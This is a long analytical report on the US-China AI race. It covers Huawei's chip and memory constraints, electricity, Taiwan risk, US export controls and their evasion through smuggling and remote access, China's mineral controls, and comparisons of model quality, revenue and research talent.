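The rated performance of Huawei's chips probably also overstates how well they work in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei is better at connecting chips. It plans to ship systems this year that link up to 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But traffic between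 distant chips in Huawei's system has to share crowded connections, whereas every chip in Nvidia's rack can reach every other at full speed. The performance of Huawei's system therefore depends on how well the software limits communication to nearby chips.

### Why memory is the first limit and performance the next

Only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Before American controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on what CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can make and what smugglers can bring in.

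Epoch splits the gap between Nvidia and Huawei into usable memory and computing power per gigabyte of that memory. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM in 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much memory and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 CXMT should have many more production lines, shrinking Nvidia's memory advantage to about 11 times. But Nvidia's newer chips will by then have nine times as much computing power per gigabyte as Huawei's, so the total gap will still be about 100 times.

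Chip performance holds Huawei back more in the later years because it can't make its transistors much smaller. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more of them into the same area. Yet Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which it expects to ship in late 2028. To do that, it would need larger pieces of silicon, more pieces in each package, or both, and either change makes a defective package more likely. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, but TSMC keeps supplying it with denser silicon.

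The size of the gap also depends on what you measure. Running a finished model is often limited more by memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of memory, than by calculation speed. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the chips it made would have 1.4% of the total bandwidth of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Those shares are still small, but China may feel the shortage less when it serves customers than when it trains new models.

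### What could overturn the forecast

More memory would help Huawei but still leave it far behind Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, it would still make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Smuggling that much would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch finds it implausible. In another optimistic case, China's memory makers expand so quickly that Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be many times its present output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

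Huawei hopes to fit more transistors in the same area with "LogicFolding", which stacks one layer of processor circuits on top of another. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and so less likely to contain a defect. If 70% of phone-sized pieces work, about half of all two-layer stacks will have two good layers. With the same density of defects, 12% of pieces the size of a large AI processor would work, and about 1% of two-layer stacks. The first folded Ascend chip is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chips.

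SMIC could also make up for weak chips by making far more of them, if it had enough lithography machines. China imported about 90 of ASML's best deep ultraviolet machines a year in 2024 and 2025. If it keeps buying at that rate, it could approach or even reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade, according to ChinaTalk's interview with Nick Brown, co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft. If the exports stopped now, China might be making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s, according to the centre's report, discussed in ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*. The centre wants to restrict these sales, so its projections deserve some caution. They don't contradict Epoch's forecast, which mostly stops at 2030, before most of the new factories would matter.

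A change of policy in Washington or Beijing could affect China's computing power faster than any of this, because a new chip process takes years to develop. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for 2026. Washington has approved the H200 for sale to China, but Beijing has in effect blocked imports to help its own chipmakers.

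### Electricity

China's clearest advantage is electricity. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States, and added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity that year. American developers often wait years for a grid connection or a gas turbine. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* lists turbine makers alongside chip designers and cloud companies among the industries AI depends on. At the world's average draw of two-thirds of a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, Nvidia's 2026 output would need about 15 gigawatts, though its newer chips use less than the average. Some of those chips will sit unused in warehouses if American utilities can't connect them.

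Cheap power lets China run inefficient chips on a large scale, as it does at Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's size partly from satellite pictures, in which moving fans on the cooling towers show that a building is running. It estimates that by August 2026 the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents and drew 170 megawatts. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly three times the world average. A country short of electricity might struggle to justify using such inefficient chips.

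China still has to make the AI chips it needs. The world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's Horinger data centre has 7% of its computing capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. To match Colossus 2 with the chips used at Horinger, China would need about 2.4 gigawatts of power, a tiny part of what it adds to its grid each year, but also more AI chips than Huawei will make in 2026.

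Free electricity wouldn't make those chips much cheaper to own, either. At six cents a kilowatt-hour, Horinger's 170 megawatts cost about $90 million a year, while the site cost an estimated $6.4 billion to build. Electricity would become a bigger advantage for China if it had plenty of chips and the United States couldn't power its own.

### A crisis over Taiwan

A war or blockade around Taiwan would hurt both countries, in different ways. On 6 October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. The calculation uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. If a carmaker buys $1 of chips and $20 of electronic parts, and chips make up a tenth of the cost of those parts, the carmaker depends on $3 of chips but buys only $1 directly. Epoch traces chips through these supply chains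 and models what would happen if Taiwan's supply failed or if trade between the rival economies broke down.

China's greater exposure makes sense, because its factories put foreign chips into so many of the world's phones, computers and appliances. However, the estimate covers all semiconductors, including those used in appliances, not just the chips that train frontier models.

For AI alone, the United States probably has more to lose than China from a conflict over Taiwan. Nearly all of its new AI chips come from TSMC, and even those made in Arizona have gone back to Taiwan for packaging. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that a conflict would threaten the future of the American AI industry, and that Washington should use this dependence to make the case for stability, including to Beijing. China would also lose a good deal,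 because the chips its companies rent abroad and smuggle in are mostly Taiwanese-made and those supplies would stop. SMIC's mainland factories could keep running if they still had imported parts and materials.

If the United States lost TSMC, it would still have a lead, at least at first, because the 30 million H100-equivalents already in American hands would still work. China has about 25 million fewer, even counting those it rents. Closing that gap would take about 25 years at the million or so a year that Huawei could make with Chinese memory in 2028, but only about two at the rate in Epoch's optimistic case for 2030. These estimates ignore chips that wear out and any new American supply from Samsung, Intel or Arizona, but they suggest that a crisis in the 2030s could change the balance far more than one in 2027.

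China could not simply seize TSMC's factories and run them, because they depend on foreign parts, software and engineers. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) suggests that a Dutch lithography machine may do more to deter a war over Taiwan than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons. But China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry, and its leaders might accept losing the factories if they thought they were about to lose the island.

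## Export controls, evasion and retaliation

Chip factories everywhere rely on American software and equipment, so the US government can restrict sales even by companies that aren't American. China can similarly restrict supplies of several metals that few other countries refine. Since 2022 each government has cut off supplies to the other, resumed some in return for concessions, and had to deal with buyers who got around its controls.

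### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, classifies AI chips mainly by how fast they calculate. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of calculations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It does half as many 16-bit calculations, so its TPP is the same at either precision.

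A seller needs a licence to sell a chip above the threshold. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse nearly every application, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each one. The rules depend heavily on the destination, and China belongs to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. BIS also keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of companies that need licences even for goods that others can buy freely.

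The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad. If a Taiwanese factory uses American technology to make an AI chip for a customer in Shenzhen, the US government claims the right to license the sale, even if the chip never enters the United States. A machine designed in the United States can be enough to trigger the rule, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip, and told exporters to presume that all of them do. It exempted companies from some allied countries. Other companies risk being put on the Entity List if they ignore the rule, which could cut them off from American parts and repairs that few chipmakers could run for long without.

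Enforcing export controls requires checking where the chips go. In 2025 BIS had only eight export-control officers stationed abroad, one of them for all of Southeast Asia, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. That December, an officer went to a warehouse in the region to inspect a company's Nvidia servers. Prosecutors say the company showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, and that it had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The case is still open. Congress has since increased funding, and BIS expects to have 20 officers by the end of 2026.

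### From the first controls to the H200

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that combined high performance with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection and kept selling to China. A year later BIS dropped connection speed and adopted performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. The new measure also stops designers from splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones that each fall below the limit. At the same time, BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers had been ordering through some of them.

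Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It has only about 15% of an H100's computing power but reads its memory somewhat faster, so it runs trained models quite well. The Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales, according to AP's *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, objected that "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips", although Lutnick's account suggested that the administration had used them that way. Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

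On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20, for a 25% fee. He argued that the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, as it announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, cap shipments of each product to China at half the number shipped to American customers. Exporters must also show that the sales won't take factory capacity away from chips for the United States.

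By the end of May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship to China, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The approved chips would have at least matched the computing power of everything Huawei will make in 2026. Nearly a third were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. But a Commerce official told Congress in July that very few chips had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. By then Beijing was blocking most of the chips Washington had approved.

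### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's BIS released its next major rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule extends the controls from companies that buy chips to companies that use them over the internet. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Data centres already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video in a social media app.

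"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. On that many chips, the hypothetical trillion-parameter model in the first section would take more than 12 years to train. The limit applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that share work, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Chinese company might therefore still rent smaller amounts of computing power in several unconnected data centres, which could serve a lot of customers but couldn't train one large model.

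The exemption for recommender systems may cause more trouble. Alibaba and ByteDance rent chips in Malaysia, and they develop advanced models as well as running online shops and video apps. Officials will have to work out which chips run recommender systems and which are used to develop advanced models, and a company can switch a chip from one use to the other with software.

BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will be diverted to China. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one. The rule may therefore give American companies a larger share of these countries' computing power, as well as making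 smuggling harder. A separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The rule also affects ordinary electronics. Since January 2025, chip factories have had to presume that any chip made with a reasonably modern process is a controlled AI chip unless somebody shows otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to show this, so Chinese designers can no longer rely on an independent packaging or testing company to confirm that a chip falls below the limits. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* reports that the two companies paused some deliveries, including phone chips, while they applied for licences. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* adds that the presumption covers production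 processes about ten years old, which factories use to make chips for televisions and cars.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because nothing is shipped to the customer. It had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that they have been illegal since October 2023, when it barred exports "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Many companies in Southeast Asia built their business on the understanding that these rentals were legal.

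The administration doesn't seem united behind the rule either. The bureau's press release described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026), an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. A week later Trump helped reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a vocal opponent of strict chip controls.

### Stockpiles, rented chips and weaker chips

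Buyers who expect a control can stock up before it starts. Chinese companies did this with high-bandwidth memory and older lithography machines. They also imported almost $18 billion of H20 chips before the April 2025 ban, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A stockpile delays a control's effect, but it runs down, and stored chips quickly become outdated when each new generation is several times faster.

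Chinese customers can rent chips abroad without moving any hardware. According to Mint, the Institute for Progress estimated in October that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power, which means it raised the total by about a third. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, wrote that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising the total by more than 60%. Both figures are rough because cloud companies don't publish how much computing power their Chinese customers use.

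The November rule had some effect almost at once. A day after it came into force, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai-based company that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027. But people in the industry expect some smaller operators that have only Chinese customers to disappear and smuggle their chips into China. China would then keep the computing power, but US officials would lose track of it.

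The US government has also been lenient about chips already in use. In June, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reported that Commerce Department guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries let firms that had bought controlled chips without a licence keep running them until further notice (FDD, 2026).

A company can also use a larger number of weaker chips, but it pays more for the same computing power. China's H20 purchases cost $18 billion and had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, which works out to roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent. The servers in the largest American smuggling case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the maker's prices. This comparison leaves out the H20's fast memory. Chinese-made chips don't have to pass through US customs, but there are too few of them.

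### How much smuggling there has been

Because smugglers don't report their sales, Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. It counted chips that went missing from legal channels, and separately estimated the number of chips that dealers were selling in China.

Epoch collected indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 to trace the missing chips. The two largest cases involve the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. BIS put Megaspeed on its blacklist in November 2026. Together with the smaller cases, the allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents.

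Epoch then had to guess how much smuggling goes unnoticed. It mainly assumes that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Dividing 300,000 by a quarter would give 1.2 million, but Epoch also discounts the allegations because courts haven't tested most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. Its median estimate using this method is 530,000.

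To estimate smuggling from the dealers' side, Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sold per year (about 200 to 12,000). It made a similar estimate for 2025 and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

Combining the two gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI compute.

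The assumed detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch's estimate. Epoch based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers are caught about as often. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents provides little independent confirmation, because ChinaTalk extended a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, and Epoch took its assumptions about dealers from that same estimate.

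Customs data provides a more independent check. Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would produce this pattern, because smugglers have to hide the shipment when it leaves Malaysia but not when it arrives in China, where selling these chips is legal. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. The gap makes large-scale smuggling through Malaysia more believable, but it provides little evidence about other routes.

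### China's controls on minerals

China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for antimony in September 2024. These metals are not rare earths, though headlines often call them that. Manufacturers use gallium in power and radio chips, germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. In December 2024, right after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of all three to the United States.

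China's share of world production varies widely among these minerals. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium but mines only 36% of its antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Some American companies got around China's export ban by sending shipments through third countries, as Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports. Chinese companies had used similar routes to get chips.

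Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage. In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it extended the controls to some goods made outside China with small amounts of Chinese material, which was close to a Chinese version of the US foreign direct product rule. Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China paused the October rare-earth controls and suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026, while the United States eased tariffs.

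Both governments kept the power to cut off each other's supplies. Chinese exporters still need licences and still can't sell to the US military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The United States kept most of its chip controls. The truce holds because each side can hurt the other and wants to avoid retaliation.

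Chinese restrictions on gallium can do damage sooner than American restrictions on AI chips. A factory that runs out of gallium may have to stop production within months. If China loses access to new chips, the ones it has will go on working, and it will fall behind over several years. But other countries can eventually refine more gallium, which they can extract while making aluminium, and China will need much longer to develop a substitute for ASML's best chipmaking machines. Beijing's leverage over gallium is therefore probably greatest now, and Washington's over chips may last longer.

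On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry said that month's US chip rule departed from the consensus reached by Trump and Xi, and threatened countermeasures, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension of the minerals ban expire ten days later, but on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The extension also covers superhard materials and tighter reviews of graphite exports, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

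Beijing thus kept exporting the minerals, but extended its pause on additional rare-earth controls by two months rather than another year. The pause and the tariff relief both end on 10 January, and Washington's deadline for data centres with Chinese customers follows on 17 February. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December, when each will have a threat he could carry out within weeks.

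### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls mostly point to China's limited supply of compute. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Huawei was still far behind Nvidia and that leaders of Chinese AI companies complain of shortages. After a classified briefing, two Republican committee chairmen reached the same conclusion in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), and named three remaining gaps in the controls: smuggling, remote access and copying models through their outputs. Outsiders can't check what the chairmen heard, but public estimates of chip production support the same conclusion.

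Critics worry more about the long run. Nvidia argues that controls shut American companies out of one of the largest technology markets and push other countries towards Chinese suppliers, as happened with 5G mobile networks. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites the Cold War, when Western controls delayed the Soviet bloc in getting technology but didn't stop it. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that a shortage of chips makes China work harder on efficient models and on using AI in factories, while it tries to build nearly the whole chip supply chain at home. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that even successful limits on training compute may not stop China from gaining an advantage in industrial AI. Factories that run open-weight models produce their own data and don't need the best chips to do it.

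Export controls could leave China with much less compute in 2026 and also give it a stronger chip industry in 2035. How much they strengthen that industry depends on how much of it China would have built anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Beijing already wanted self-reliance and restricts foreign firms as its own become more capable. Rising Chinese investment in chips is therefore not enough to show that the controls caused it.

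The two sides also tend to treat all the controls as one policy. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, while a ban on lithography machines limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. Policymakers could consistently allow H200 sales to China while banning sales of the machines, which would reduce both the demand for Chinese chips and their supply.

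H200 sales to China should have tested the critics' argument. If Washington had allowed the sales and Chinese buyers had dropped Huawei, Trump's reasoning would have looked sound. But Beijing blocked the imports, so Huawei kept its customers. Supporters of controls can say that China was going to close its market whatever Washington did. Critics can reply that Beijing closed it because it had learned from four years of controls not to depend on American suppliers. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies still badly wanted Nvidia's products. This doesn't settle the dispute, because it means both that Nvidia was losing a large market and that the controls were keeping a lot of computing power out of China.

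Better evidence on China's compute should arrive in 2027. If American customers are renting the Malaysian chips by that summer, and trade records show no new surge of servers into China, the November rule will have reduced China's supply. If inspectors find empty racks, the rule will mostly have led renters to smuggle chips instead. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which would help. For now, even China's total compute is uncertain, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims only that its estimate is right to within a factor of ten.

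The claim about self-reliance will take longer to judge. The most useful evidence would come from the steps where China is weakest, such as the share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory that works and the number of chips SMIC can make without imported machines. If these improve much faster than forecasters expected, and fastest for the goods that Washington restricted most tightly, the critics will have a strong case. The test of Nvidia's warning about other countries is whether Huawei, which can't yet make enough chips for China, starts winning large data-centre contracts abroad.

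## How far apart American and Chinese AI are

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were several months behind the best American ones. Chinese AI companies earned about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, and had less than a sixth of the computing power available to American companies. But Chinese factories were installing far more robots than American factories. How well the export controls have kept China behind depends partly on which of these gaps you measure.

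### Model quality

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) has made the most direct comparison. In April it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and several American models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of problems for AI systems. V4 Pro did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI uses a method from educational testing to combine the benchmark results. Each model gets an ability score θ and each problem a difficulty score δ, and the model's chance of solving the problem is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). When the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%. CAISI then rescales the ability scores so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a problem. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On a problem that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93%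 of the time.

DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. But DeepSeek chose those tests, and developers can train models to do well on public benchmarks, sometimes by accident because the problems are in the training data. CAISI belongs to one of the rival governments, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and kept some secret. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On PortBench, a secret test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%.

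Epoch AI finds a shorter lag. On its capabilities index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier Epoch analysis. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but the index gap is between open and closed models rather than between countries. It is also hard to convert points on the index into months. The average gap of eight points was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

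The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, four months behind the frontier on short cyber tasks. It was nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because a step was too hard or because it couldn't sustain such a long plan. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

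Rankings can change within weeks. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, came third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in July but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A recent change in the index's tests had slightly hurt the Chinese models. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine months, but this is a guess about the effects of tighter American policy, and no test supports it yet.

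In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between DeepSeek and its US rivals at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's model. But on Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 28% behind the leader. These percentages are a poor guide to ability, because scores bunch together once most models can solve most of the problems, and the last few points may come from the hardest ones.

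China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the 3% figure in the Chinese state press. Some Americans also find it useful to say the gap is small. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited the latest Chinese advances, including Kimi K3, to argue that the United States couldn't risk slowing its companies with excessive regulation.

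### Money

American companies are much further ahead in revenue. Epoch AI compared China's six leading AI firms with OpenAI and Anthropic, looking at revenue from consumer apps, model access, business and government projects, and licensing, as well as the cloud and advertising income that AI brings in indirectly. The American total is somewhat inflated. According to another Epoch AI analysis, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales.

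According to the asset manager Evli, Bloomberg put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July and OpenAI's at $40 billion in August. If the six Chinese firms together earned a tenth of that combined $105 billion, they would make about $10 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone.

Chinese companies earn little even though many people use their models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, the Chinese share rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Bloomberg figures that Evli cites. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most, and large companies often buy directly from a developer, so the Chinese share of the whole market is likely lower.

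Mint reports that more than 1,100 language models compete in China, and that Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the resulting price war could keep the industry unprofitable until 2030. Chinese businesses also spend little on AI software because labour is relatively cheap and many industries haven't fully digitised their work, according to ChinAI's *The Cold Reality for Chinese AI Start-ups*. Kling AI, a Chinese video tool, makes 70% of its revenue abroad.

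The largest American companies are projected to have about seven and a half times as much capital spending in 2026 as their Chinese counterparts. Figures for private investment would leave out some of the Chinese money, because state funds also back AI companies there. But extra money would be of limited help to Chinese developers while they can't buy enough good chips.

### Researchers

China leads the world in AI publications, citations and patents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. But the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025, compared with China's 30, partly because many Chinese researchers work for American institutions.

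More than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025 were Chinese, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. But Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their researchers have fewer chips for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

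These figures describe people who had already reached the United States. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. The number had therefore fallen by about 45% before last year's drop. Incomplete records of recent moves may partly explain the drop, but moving has also become harder. In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. If the decline lasts, it will probably affect American laboratories slowly, as fewer newcomers gain the experience to lead projects.

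### Offices and factories

China's government wants AI in use throughout the economy. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for a programme called "AI Plus", which covers industry, scientific research, consumer goods and public services. The government wants "penetration" of AI agents and new AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A factory with one smart camera could count the same towards those targets as a factory that AI largely runs. Qian warns that outsiders often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

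China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of all those installed worldwide, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI, but they give China factories, parts suppliers and technicians that could help it adopt smarter machines. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, has reported an adjusted net profit of about $87 million, while many of its competitors lose money, according to Fortune (2026).

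The United States probably has the advantage in offices, because more of its companies already work with software that AI can operate. Chinese consumers use chatbots heavily, and ByteDance's Doubao is the most popular, but Semafor reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are now turning to business customers in search of profits. Surveys of companies don't show which country is ahead, since a firm can say it uses AI even if only one employee has a chatbot.

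### How China stays close with so little compute

Training a single model takes only a small part of a country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Ten thousand H100s could do that in about 17 days, and Chinese companies have access to the equivalent of several million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute, all American-owned, together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

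Chinese developers have also become very efficient. Kimi K2.5 scores about the same on Epoch's index as xAI's Grok 4, which was released six months earlier, but used roughly one-eightieth of the training compute. Both compute figures are estimates, and Epoch calls the one for Grok 4 speculative. Grok 4 also used an unusually large amount of compute. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which scores slightly higher than either model, is only about eleven times the figure for Kimi K2.5.

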